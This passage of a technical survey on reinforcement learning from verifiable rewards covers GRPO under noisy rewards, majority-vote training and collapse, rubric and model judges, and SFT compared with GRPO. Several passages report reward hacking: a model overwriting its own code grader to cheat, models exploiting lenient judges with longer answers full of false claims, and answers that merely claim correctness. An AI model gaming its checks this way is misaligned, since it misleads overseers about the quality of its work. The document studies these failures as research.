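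The two explanations overlap, since Wu and colleagues also rely on clipping and argue that the likely tokens it favours are memorised answers. Some of the gain may have another cause. Wu and colleagues found that the chat template, the standard text that marks the user's turn and the model's, considerably lowers the base model's score, so much of the apparent improvement from training only brought the model back to what it scored without the template. MATH-500 is therefore a poor benchmark for deciding whether Qwen2.5-Math has learned anything, and it is the one on which the random reward looked best.

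### How much noise GRPO can tolerate

A random reward contains no information, but most faulty rewards contain some. By the formula from the first section, random errors leave a share $1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$ of the signal, so reversing 40% of all rewards leaves 20%. Gupta and Joshi bring together experiments that added a known amount of error:

| Error added | Result |
|---|---|
| Rewards reversed on 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B | 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without errors |
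| Rewards reversed on 50% of questions, same model | No learning |
| Rewards reversed on 30% of questions, Llama-3.1-8B | Collapse |
| Rewards reversed for up to 15% of whole groups | Best validation reward within 2 points of the clean run |
| Rewards reversed for 10% of individual rollouts | 3.0 to 4.7 points lost |
| 10% of reference answers replaced by the model's own wrong answers | 1.5 points lost |
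| All reference answers replaced in this way | 9.8 points lost |

The first two rows come from Lv and colleagues (2025), who used PPO. Their run at 50% is a useful control because the reward at that rate is unrelated to correctness. The model didn't learn in that run, so random rewards alone don't explain why it still learned at 40%.

Reversing individual rewards does more damage than reversing whole groups, although the formula gives both the same signal. The likely reason is that individual errors create a signal in groups that should have none. Suppose the model answers a question correctly eight times out of eight. If the verifier reverses the whole group, all eight rewards are still equal, so every advantage is still zero. If it reverses each reward with a 10% chance, there is a 57% chance of at least one error, and a single error gives a correct answer an advantage of −2.65. As the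 model improves, more of its groups become uniform, and more of its updates come from such errors.

The choice of model and training settings matters at least as much. El Mansouri and colleagues found that random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. They trained for a fixed number of passes with a KL penalty and no clipping. In a short test, restoring the clipping recovered about 6 points. The KL penalty may account for some of the loss, since Rad and colleagues predict that noise slows learning without lowering final accuracy, but only when there is no such penalty.

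The last two rows of the table concern a different kind of error. A wrong reference answer is wrong every time the question comes up, so if the model often gives that answer, it will keep earning rewards for it. The same thing happened on a small scale in the sail problem, where the plausible wrong answer 4 did more harm than the absurd 929725. Training with every label wrong lost only 9.8 points, which resembles the small gap between correct and incorrect rewards in *Spurious Rewards*. However, pass@k fell below that of the untrained model for every $k$ above 1. Methods that correct the gradient for a known error rate also failed on these labels, even with the true rate, because they assume that errors are independent of the question. Rechecking the labels was the only remedy that worked.

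No single percentage describes how much reward noise GRPO can tolerate. A strong model can learn well when many questions have randomly reversed rewards, but 44 of the 46 training studies in the survey used a Qwen model, and the Llama result suggests that other model families are more sensitive to this noise.

### Errors that the model learns to cause

Unlike random errors, a false positive that the model can learn to trigger can ruin a run, as Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiment with the word "python" showed. They also tried a verifier that accepted any answer beginning with "Certainly", and accuracy levelled off at 64.3% instead of collapsing. A trigger that worked only half the time did no such harm. The damage depended on how much extra reward the trigger brought, multiplied by how often the model already used it before training.

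Letting a model change its verifier is even worse. When Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, could overwrite the program that evaluated its code, it ended up cheating in 99.9% of its attempts and solving 1.2% of the problems.

Mixing in a reliable verifier helps only partly. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, using one every ten steps let a stalled run recover, but it had to be used every second step to prevent collapse, and even then the model kept writing the trigger.

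### Voting instead of an answer key

In *Spurious Rewards*, rewarding the majority-vote answer worked nearly as well as rewarding the correct one, which suggests that a model could be trained without an answer key. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) developed this idea into test-time reinforcement learning, in which the model trains on the test questions without seeing their answers. For each question, the model writes 64 answers, and the most common one becomes the label. GRPO then trains on 32 of the 64, with a reward of 1 for matching the label. Unlike *Spurious Rewards*, *TTRL* takes a new vote each time a question comes up, so the labels can improve or get worse along with the model.

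In the 17 × 24 example, suppose four of eight attempts give 408, two give 398, one gives 418 and one gives 428. The most common answer is correct, so voting gives every attempt the same reward as an answer key would. The four correct attempts get +1 and the others −1.

Now suppose that only two attempts give 408, while three make the same slip and give 398:

| Answer | Attempts | Advantage from the vote | Advantage from the answer key |
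|---|---|---|---|
| 408 | 2 | −0.77 | +1.73 |
| 398 | 3 | +1.29 | −0.58 |
| 418, 428 and 388 | 1 each | −0.77 | −0.58 |

Training makes 398 more likely and 408 less likely, so 398 will probably win the next vote by a wider margin. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this loop and tries to break it by checking answers with tools.

Taking more votes doesn't always correct a wrong majority. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two causes. If the model's most probable answer is the correct one, 408, but eight attempts happen to favour 398, a larger sample will usually fix the vote. If 398 is itself the most probable answer, a larger sample makes it more likely that the wrong answer wins.

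### What TTRL gained

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 46.7% → 83.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, without extended thinking | 26.9% → 46.7% | 82.3% → 89.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B | 51.7% → 69.2% | 89.6% → 90.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6% → 10.0% | 48.6% → 63.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 0.8% → 0.0% | 40.8% → 51.0% |

On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored almost as high as it did when trained on the same test questions with their correct answers. Training on one benchmark also raised its scores on the others, so it was doing more than settling on answers to particular questions. But on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, its score fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. The model had also memorised parts of both benchmarks in the table, so its results are the least reliable of the five.

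Zuo and colleagues were surprised that the method worked on AIME, where only 37% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority answers were correct at first. They point out that 92% of the rewards were still correct. When a model's wrong answers are scattered, most of them differ from a wrong majority answer too, so they correctly get no reward. They call this a "lucky hit".

That 92% is less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose 64 attempts contain 2 correct answers, 10 copies of one wrong answer and 52 other wrong answers. The vote then gives the right reward to 52 of the 64, or 81%. But it rejects every correct answer, so $\rho^- = 1$ and the remaining signal is

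$$1 - \rho^+ - 1 = -\rho^+ = -\tfrac{10}{62} \approx -0.16$$

When the majority is wrong, the signal is negative no matter how many of the rewards are right. TTRL's improvement must therefore come mainly from questions where the majority is right, and from what the model learns there that carries over to the rest. The AIME result fits this, since 37% of the labels were right at the start and the model finished at 40.2%. But on AMC, a smaller model's average accuracy ended more than 20 points above that of its original majority vote, so the later votes must have improved too.

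TTRL needs a model that is already fairly good at the task. It raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score by 45 points on the easiest level of MATH-500 and by 17 on the hardest. TTRL is also sensitive to the sampling temperature and the batch size. That may explain why *Spurious Rewards*, which tried it on ten models without much tuning, found that it worked on Qwen but often failed on other families.

### Collapse

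TTRL's experiments used small test sets. Longer training on ordinary training sets usually fails when the rewards come from the model itself. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which all such rewards, including majority votes and measures of the model's confidence, eventually led to collapse, even the most stable ones after roughly 1,000 steps. In one majority-vote run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the reward kept rising. In another study, accuracy on the model's own rollouts fell from 44.0% to 2.4%.

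The reward can't be used to detect this failure, because a model that always gives the same wrong answer still gets full reward. The failure may not show up in average accuracy either. In one study, pooled over three models, the models stopped solving 21.6% of the problems after training and started solving only 0.7%, while pass@1 held steady or rose.

### Hiding the answer from the update

In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked at what models write when they collapse. The number of different final answers in each batch shrank until the model gave the same answer to every question, which is the easiest way to win a vote and takes no reasoning.

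Their method, OM-GRPO, still uses the final answers to compute rewards but leaves the tokens inside the answer box out of the update. Training can then change the reasoning and the formatting, but it can't directly make a popular answer more likely. The reward is also graded. In the first 17 × 24 example, 408 gets a reward of 4/8, 398 gets 2/8, and the other two answers get 1/8 each. To get more votes with little compute, the software prompts the model with pairs of its own solutions to produce a short final answer.

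The team trained three models on 7,500 MATH problems and averaged nine benchmarks:

| Model | Before training | Majority vote | OM-GRPO | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 24.0% | 32.6% | 35.2% | 35.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 28.0% | 30.9% | 31.2% | 31.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.5% | 41.4% | 43.3% | 43.9% |

OM-GRPO came within 0.7 points of training on correct answers, and it did not collapse. For the methods that did collapse, the table shows the best checkpoint, which the team found with a labelled validation set. Someone without labels couldn't have picked that checkpoint, so in practice OM-GRPO's advantage over ordinary voting is larger than the table shows.

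The mask doesn't correct a wrong majority. If most attempts compute 17 × 4 as 58, the vote still rewards reasoning with that error. A model also often states its result just before the box, as in "so 17 × 24 = 398", and those tokens remain in the update.

### Buying a few labels

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, first tested whether wrong majorities cause the collapse. They trained three Qwen3 models on majority votes, then repeated the runs without the questions on which the majority was wrong. Performance stayed stable in the repeated runs. Finding those questions requires the answer key, so the experiment identifies the cause of the collapse but doesn't provide a practical fix. It does show that a developer might need labels for only some of the questions.

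To find the most valuable ones, they compare the advantages from the vote, $\tilde{A}_i$, with those from the answer key, $A_i$:

$$s = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{G} (A_i - \tilde{A}_i)^2}$$

If the majority is right, the gap between the advantages from the vote and those from the answer key is zero, and a label would be a waste of money. In the example where 398 beats 408 by three votes to two, the gap is 4.8. If all eight attempts are wrong and three of them agree, the answer key would give every attempt an advantage of zero, and the gap is 2.8. Labels are therefore worth most where the correct answer is present but outvoted, because GRPO then has a correct attempt to reinforce once the label identifies it.

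The gap can't be computed before buying the label, so CARE predicts it. It uses two small neural networks, whose inputs are the spread of answers, their lengths and the model's internal activations. The first network estimates whether the majority answer is right. CARE keeps the majority votes with the highest estimates, giving less weight to the doubtful ones, buys labels for the questions with the largest predicted gap, and drops the rest. The purchased labels also help train the two networks.

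With labels for 20% of the prompts, CARE consistently beat TTRL on mathematics and logic, and its results were much closer to those of training with every label. The choice of which questions to label was essential, since using the same labeling budget on random questions did not prevent collapse in preliminary tests.

Checking a model's answers can also replace buying correct ones. Gupta and Joshi report that requiring a Lean proof of the majority answer gave an average of 35.40% over nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56% when using correct answers. In another study, a checking tool was right only 25% to 39% of the time when it approved an answer. Using it only to weight votes still improved on plain voting, but using it to discard answers made the results worse.

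### What this means for verifiable rewards

The strongest results for random rewards come from one family of models on benchmarks it had partly memorised. They cast doubt on any claim that a new training method works because it improves Qwen2.5-Math on MATH-500. Some of the gain from the sail problem is open to the same doubt, although rewarding the correct answer did work better there than rewards that ignored correctness. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends running a random or other meaningless reward as a control and testing on several model families. These checks take little work compared with building a training set based on a mistaken conclusion.

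These results are much weaker evidence against verifiers. A random reward can strengthen a habit that happens to be good, but it carries no information about when the habit fails. In *Spurious Rewards*, correct rewards at first made Qwen2.5-Math-7B write more code, as the other rewards did. With correct rewards, the model later used less code as its reasoning in prose became more accurate. The meaningless rewards did not produce this later change.

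A developer with many prompts and no answers can reasonably start with majority voting if the model already gives the correct answer more often than any single wrong one. The developer should first set aside a few hundred labelled questions to check accuracy, because the voting reward can keep rising while accuracy collapses. After that, the developer should label questions on which the model's votes are split.

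## Rubrics and model judges where no program can check

Answer keys and majority votes both need final answers that a program can compare, which medical advice usually lacks. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train a model on medical questions. A second language model, the judge, marked every answer against a rubric, which is a list of criteria written for that question. On a medical benchmark, their best version scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than a model trained with a judge that had no rubric.

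### From a medical question to an advantage

One question is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. The usual formula multiplies his base deficit, a measure of the missing alkali, by his weight and by 0.3, which gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents (mEq). The reference answer is only about 150 mEq, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky.

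A language model read each question with its reference answer and wrote the rubric, which had 7.5 criteria on average. It labelled every criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall, meaning a common mistake to avoid. Gunjal and colleagues gave these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. During training, the judge decides whether an answer meets criterion $j$ ($c_j = 1$) or not ($c_j = 0$), and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

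$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

The table applies this to four criteria, adapted from the published rubric, and a group of three answers.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends about 150 mEq in the first four hours | 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | 0.7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Notes that the base deficit means severe acidosis | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
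| Avoids giving the full 780 mEq at once | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Reward** | | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.10 |
| **Advantage** | | +1.12 | +0.19 | −1.31 |

Answer B, for example, gets a reward of (1.0 + 0.9) / 2.9 = 0.66. The mean of the three rewards is 0.59 and the standard deviation is 0.37, so B's advantage is 0.07 / 0.37 = 0.19. GRPO then uses the advantages as it does with a verifier.

One mistake by the judge changes every advantage in the group. If it wrongly credits B with the explanation, B's advantage triples to +0.57 and A's falls to +0.83. Mistakes matter even more when the answers are equally good. Suppose all three deserve full marks, but the judge misses the optional criterion in one of them. The rewards are 1.00, 1.00 and 0.90, and the advantages are +0.71, +0.71 and −1.41. Two right answers and one completely wrong one would get the same advantages, because dividing by the standard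 deviation removes the size of the difference.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried a version without weights, in which the judge reads the rubric and gives the answer a single score from 1 to 10. This version did best overall.

### What the rubrics added

The main runs trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 20,000 prompts in medicine and about 20,000 in science, with 16 rollouts per prompt and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The medical model was tested on HealthBench, which has 5,000 clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians. The science model was tested on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice set, where rubrics beat the judge without a rubric by up to 7% in relative terms. Writing a rubric for each question worked better than using the same four generic criteria, such as concision, for every question.

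A smaller experiment shows where the gain came from. The team trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others:

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4% |
| GRPO, judge sees only the question and answer | 23.9% |
| GRPO, judge also sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| GRPO, model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| GRPO, human-written rubric | 34.8% |
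| GRPO, model-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Showing the judge a reference answer produced 7.8 points of the 12-point difference between the second row and the last. Gunjal and colleagues describe even the weakest rubric version as significantly better than comparison with a reference answer, but the difference is 0.3 points. Rubrics helped most when their writer had a good answer to work from, and model-written rubrics were then about as useful as human-written ones.

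The weighting mattered little, as the model scored 37.2% with the full rubrics and 38.8% without the importance labels. Removing the pitfall criteria changed nothing. The team attributes this to the difficulty of predicting a model's worst mistakes, but the wording of the criteria may be another reason. The formula gives credit for meeting a pitfall criterion, but the pitfall criterion in the published bicarbonate rubric begins "Does not mention the risks", so a judge that applied it literally would reward answers that leave out the warning.

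Model-written rubrics can also repeat errors from the question. A published chemistry question asks about "immulcifiers", apparently a garbled form of "emulsifiers", and its rubric rewards answers for explaining how immulcifiers affect solubility. The reference answer is a single sentence, so the model had to make up most of the criteria.

### What is lost without a program

Unlike the verdict of a program that compares two numbers, a judge's verdict depends on which model does the judging. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared several judges with the majority vote of a panel of three of the strongest models then available. GPT-5 agreed with the panel on 92.6% of medical criteria, GPT-4o-mini on 82.9% and Qwen3-30B-A3B on only 61.9%. The Qwen model's errors were almost all generous, with 37.1% of its verdicts crediting something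 the panel rejected and 1.0% rejecting something the panel credited.

A judge can also fail to return a usable score. *Writer-R1* (2026), which trains a model on open-ended writing, then gives the answer a reward of 0.4. Because GRPO compares each answer's reward with those of the others in its group, this counts against the answer when the others are good and in its favor when they are poor.

Judging can be cheap on a small scale. In *Autorubric* (2026), it cost about $12 for 50 training steps with roughly 320 prompts. The average rubric score on 81 other prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795, although *Autorubric* also used those prompts to choose the checkpoint. Better judges cost more, which Mahmoud and colleagues give as one reason weak ones remain common.

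The most serious loss is resistance to optimisation, which was also DeepSeek's main reason for keeping neural reward models away from reasoning tasks. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real quality, $B$ is the judge's bias and $\epsilon$ is random noise. The bias does harm when it differs within a group. If the judge favours long answers, say, training rewards length along with quality.

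### When the score rises and quality does not

Mahmoud and colleagues measured how far the two can diverge. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science prompts, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. The panel of three models regraded the answers during training but did not affect the rewards.

With GPT-4o-mini, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. The team also looked at the criteria the judge had newly credited since the previous check. All three panel models rejected 39% of these credits at the start of the medical run and 65% by the end. In science, the share rose from 63% to 75%. The judge typically gave credit for criteria the answer only partly met or for points the answer never made. On HealthBench, the medical model peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by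 step 450.

GPT-OSS-120B did much better. The panel rejected 15% to 28% of the new credits, with no upward trend, and the HealthBench score kept improving to the end. Each setting had only one training run, but the pattern with the weak judge also appeared in models of 14 and 32 billion parameters.

The rubrics remained flawed even with a better judge. The panel compared the medical model trained with the strong judge to the same model before training. It preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it could see the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it couldn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 points lower for factual correctness and 2.91 points lower for conciseness.

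The likely cause is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight went to criteria that an answer meets by including something, and less than 9% to avoiding errors or unwanted content. Rubric writers can list the facts that belong in an answer, but not every way it could be wrong or long-winded. The model learned to write longer answers with more claims, and more of those claims were false.

This weakens the evidence from *Rubrics as Rewards*. The paper used GPT-4o-mini both as the judge in training and to grade the HealthBench results, and about three-quarters of the weight in HealthBench's rubrics goes to criteria that reward an answer for including something. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is smaller but more trustworthy, because its questions are multiple choice and have a correct answer.

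A rubric can also stop being useful as the model's scores rise. In one run described in *OPD Before RL* (2026), all eight answers got full marks in 41.2% of groups after 600 steps, so the rubric no longer distinguished between answers in those groups. Some high scores went to answers that merely claimed to be correct. Scores fell when the judge had to quote the passage that met each criterion.

A developer can watch for these problems by having a stronger judge from another model family grade some answers throughout training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does this every 20 steps on prompts unlike the training ones. If the training judge's score rises while the other's falls, the model is exploiting the training judge. A constant difference between the scores may only mean that one judge is stricter. If both judges use the same rubric, both will miss problems it doesn't cover, so some checks should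 be done without it.

### Using a reference answer directly

If a question has a reference answer, a judge can decide whether the model's answer matches it, which is a narrower task than rating quality. This suits questions with one correct answer that can be phrased in many ways. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) uses expert-written answers this way across many subjects.

Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, did without a judge altogether. In the 17 × 24 example, their method takes the model's working, replaces its final answer with 408, and measures how probable the model finds 408 at that point. Good working should make the reference answer more likely. For a reference answer $a^*$ of several tokens, the reward averages their probabilities:

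$$r = \frac{1}{|a^*|} \sum_t \pi_\theta(a^*_t \mid x, z, a^*_{<t})$$

where $z$ is the working. Averaging matters a great deal. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, raising the first to 0.05 multiplies their product by five but moves their average only from 0.54 to 0.55. When the team used the product instead, accuracy on TheoremQA, a set of science and mathematics questions, fell from 55.4% to 33.5%.

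The final reward is $r$ minus the same average computed without any working, with negative results set to zero. The subtraction alone would change nothing within a group, because it is the same for every answer. It has an effect only because of the cut-off, which gives a reward of zero to all working that makes the reference answer less likely.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 77,000 prompts from outside mathematics. Its average on four general benchmarks rose from 44.9% to 56.1%. Training with rule-based rewards gave 54.7%, and an earlier model trained with a specialised verifier scored 54.8%. On a Llama model, the method beat rule-based rewards by 4.1 points. The method never checks the answer the model wrote, but this seems to do little harm when answers are short.

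Long answers are much harder. If a model gives each token of a 200-token reference answer a probability of 0.8, the whole answer has a probability of $0.8^{200}$, or about $4 \times 10^{-20}$, so the reward is practically zero however good the reasoning is. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, confirmed this on about 50,000 mathematical proofs, using two 3-billion-parameter models and a relative of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation. Rewarding the probability of the whole proof taught the models nothing. Rewarding its logarithm worked, but only as well as SFT, and the Llama model's reasoning shrank from 474 tokens to about 9. Because the model had stopped reasoning before it answered, the method had more or less turned into SFT.

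Even on short answers, the logarithm did worse than ordinary right-or-wrong rewards when the model sampled its tokens randomly. On the MATH benchmark, the Qwen model scored 44.2% after training with the logarithm and 55.4% after training with right-or-wrong rewards. When it always chose the most likely token, the logarithm was slightly ahead, at 56.8% to 55.9%. Kwiatkowski and colleagues mention another group that eventually beat SFT on long answers by training about ten times longer, so the approach may still work there with enough computation.

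### Judging proofs

DeepSeek had left proofs out of R1's training, but it returned to them in late 2025 with a judge trained to score them. For *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) collected 17,503 proof problems and had mathematicians score a sample of model-written proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1. They used GRPO to train the judge, with a reward of $1 - |s' - s|$, where $s$ is the mathematicians' score and $s'$ is the judge's.

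A judge could earn this reward by giving a bad proof the right score, even if it made up the faults it reported. The team therefore trained a second judge to check whether the reported faults were real, and multiplied the first judge's reward by the second judge's score.

The model that writes the proofs also has to assess its own work. Apart from a format check, its reward is

$$R = 0.76 \times (\text{proof score}) + 0.24 \times (\text{accuracy of its own assessment})$$

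A worthless proof earns 0 if the model presents it as perfect, but up to 0.24 if the model accurately describes the proof's faults. The model earns the most by finding and fixing its mistakes before it answers.

Human mathematicians graded the final competition results, so the scores do not depend on the trained judge. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition. This took a great deal of computation, starting with 64 proofs per problem and 64 checks of each proof.

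By April 2026, a much smaller model could learn from having its proofs judged. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 5,000 olympiad problems. For each problem, Gemini 3 Pro wrote a marking scheme from 0 to 7 points, with credit for intermediate results, a list of claims that earn nothing, and deductions for particular gaps. GPT-OSS-20B judged the proofs during training. It graded nearly as well as a model six times its size and was faster, which mattered because every batch contained 1,024 proofs.

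| Model | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.4% | 19.5% | 55.8% |
| After SFT on a stronger model's proofs | 39.5% | 33.3% | 57.5% |
| After SFT and GRPO | 40.0% | 44.9% | 67.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro graded the two proof benchmarks and also wrote the marking schemes used in training, so those scores are not fully independent. IMO-AnswerBench, in the last column, is better evidence. Its final answers can be checked, and the model did not train on questions of that kind, so it can't have gained ten points by learning what a judge rewards. A team member who reviewed a sample of the proofs also agreed with Gemini's grades on most of them and found no clear sign of reward hacking.

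Model judges may work better for proofs than for medical advice because a marking scheme for a proof can take away most of the points for one false step, while the medical rubrics took away little for a false claim. A judge can also find a false step by reading the proof itself, but checking medical advice can require outside knowledge, such as whether a drug dose is safe.

### Making a task easier to check

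A program can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, so the proof needs no judge. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) uses Lean's feedback to reward individual steps as well as the whole proof. Lean checks each step by rule, so these rewards don't require a learned model like the one DeepSeekMath used for its step-by-step rewards.

Most tasks can't be made fully formal, but many have parts that a program can check. *Monitorable Chart Reasoning Agents via Verifiable Process Rewards* (Sinha, Frunza and colleagues, 2026) describes training models to answer questions about charts. Before answering, the model must name the type of chart and write out its data as a table. A program compares the chart type, every column heading and every cell with the true values, and accepts numerical answers within a tolerance. Only the explanation of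 the calculation has no single correct version, so the program measures how similar its meaning is to that of a reference explanation. The team also divides by the standard deviation only when it is above 1, which keeps small differences in reward from becoming large advantages.

Rubrics can also divide the work between a model judge and a program. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), the judge only extracts the relevant value from the answer for some criteria, and a program then scores it. A language model can find a number in a paragraph much more easily than it can decide whether the number is right. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes a study in which training with verifiable rewards for closed questions and rubrics for open ones worked better than training with either alone.

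Verifiability is therefore a matter of degree, and a developer can often increase it by changing what the model has to write. Kyars argues in the online book *What is RLVR?* that "the more verifiable a task, the more we can improve it". The bicarbonate question, for example, could ask for the dose on a separate line. A program could then check whether the dose is close to 150 mEq, which would settle the essential criterion and the pitfall, together worth 1.9 of the example's 2.9 points. The judge would decide only whether the explanation is adequate, so an answer that recommended the full 780 mEq could earn at most about a third of the reward, however persuasive it was.

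## Supervised fine-tuning and GRPO on the same tasks

For many tasks, a developer can train a model on demonstrations, score its outputs with a program, or do both. For example, a model learning to turn product descriptions into catalogue entries can imitate existing entries, or a program can score the entries it writes. In August 2026, Microsoft's *When Does RL Actually Help Fine-Tuning?* examined when reinforcement learning helps after SFT, using structured output and Amazon Berkeley Objects (ABO), a public set of product listings. It controlled for difficulty and concluded that headroom, the room left for improvement, is not enough to make GRPO worthwhile.

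One reason is that GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group of answers to the same question. Suppose SFT produces two models that both score 60%. The first has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly, so about 98% of its groups of eight contain both right and wrong answers. The second always gets the same 60% of the questions right and the rest wrong. It has as much room to improve as the first, but each of its groups is all right or all wrong, so GRPO has no differences to learn from.

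*Limits of Difficulty Scaling* reports a similar limit in models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. GRPO did not reliably improve them on the hardest mathematics problems, where they had the most room to improve. Training only on the easier problems matched the accuracy of training on all the problems at every level of difficulty, and took about 45% as many steps.

### What one example tells the model

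SFT raises the probability of a fixed text, token by token. GRPO works on text that the model has just written, and each answer brings back about one number. The difference in information is easy to estimate. A token to which the model gave probability $p$ carries $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so a 200-token demonstration whose tokens each had a probability of 0.8 carries

$$200 \times \log_2(1/0.8) \approx 64 \text{ bits}$$

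A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit, and less if the result was predictable. For a model that succeeds with probability $p$, the average is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

| Success rate | Bits per rollout | Bits per group of eight |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 8.0 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 3.8 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 0.6 |

By this count, one demonstration carries as much information as eight groups at the best possible difficulty, or about a hundred at a success rate of 1%. But most of its 64 bits concern wording, such as the writer's choice of "so" or "therefore", while the reward only reflects whether the answer was right. SFT can therefore teach a model something new quickly, but it also teaches a lot that the model doesn't need to learn.

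*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* starts from a related puzzle. RLHF works better than training on the data directly, even though passing the data through a reward model can only lose information and sampling from the policy can't create any. A verifier differs somewhat because its answer key or tests add outside information. But a good demonstration usually contains the right answer too, so the answer key alone can't explain any advantage GRPO has over supervised fine-tuning.

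Part of the explanation may be that GRPO applies the little information in its rewards to the model's own outputs. If a model tends to write 17 × 4 = 58, supervised fine-tuning on a demonstration with 68 raises the probability of 68 in that one context, as the demonstrator worded it. GRPO penalises the 58 wherever the model writes it, including in solutions no demonstrator would have thought of.

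Generating rollouts for GRPO takes much more computation than training on demonstrations. All the tokens of a demonstration are known in advance, so the software can process them in parallel, whereas the model has to generate a rollout one token at a time. A person or a stronger model has to write the demonstrations, but they can be reused for many passes and for other models.

### The same prompts and the same verifier

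Comparing GRPO with SFT on a stronger model's solutions changes both the training method and the information supplied. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, kept the information the same by giving both methods the same right-or-wrong check. The SFT method was rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), in which the model trains on its own correct answers as if they were demonstrations. Shao and colleagues compared GRPO with a similar method in the DeepSeekMath paper, but there GRPO also had a reward model's graded scores.

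The task was a kind of counting puzzle with one whole-number answer. A typical problem might be to take the numbers from 10 to 60, keep the multiples of 7, add 1 to each and find the median, which is 36. Chaudhry trained Qwen3-4B-Base on at most 100 such problems, with three seeds per setting. On the first two sets below, both methods had 19,200 rollouts. RFT drew all of its rollouts from the untrained model, while GRPO drew 64 per step from the model as trained so far. For each set of problems, Chaudhry tried nine configurations of RFT and only one of GRPO, so poor tuning of RFT probably doesn't explain the result.

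| Training problems | RFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 100 easy | 65.9% | 74.3% |
| 100 of mixed difficulty | 69.6% | 78.8% |
| The 73 mixed ones that the model sometimes solved | 66.9% | 77.8% |

The model scored 67.3% before training, so RFT hardly improved it. GRPO's advantage came mostly from hard problems. The model solved 29.0% of these before training, at most 29.7% after RFT, and 58.0% after GRPO on the mixed set. The model learns little about hard problems from RFT because RFT keeps only correct answers, which are mostly to easy problems. Only 595 of the 7,961 answers kept from the mixed set were to hard problems.

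Chaudhry had predicted that RFT would recover most of GRPO's advantage if it trained only on the 73 informative problems, but it did slightly worse. Fresher data helped. When RFT ran in three rounds, each with new answers from the latest model, it gained 3.2 points, about 30% of the gap. The other 70% could come from GRPO's use of failed answers or from its sampling a new batch at each of 300 steps, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

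The results also fit the idea that GRPO makes a model more reliable without adding to what it can solve. With random sampling, single-attempt accuracy rose from 42.5% to between 70.1% and 77.1%, but the untrained model already solved 98% of a 100-problem sample within 64 attempts. On problems larger than those in training, up to 55% of GRPO's answers hit the length limit, so Chaudhry draws no conclusion about these problems. The study covers only one synthetic task and one model, though GRPO's advantage over RFT on the ordinary test remained even when Chaudhry counted every cut-off RFT answer as right and every cut-off GRPO answer as wrong.

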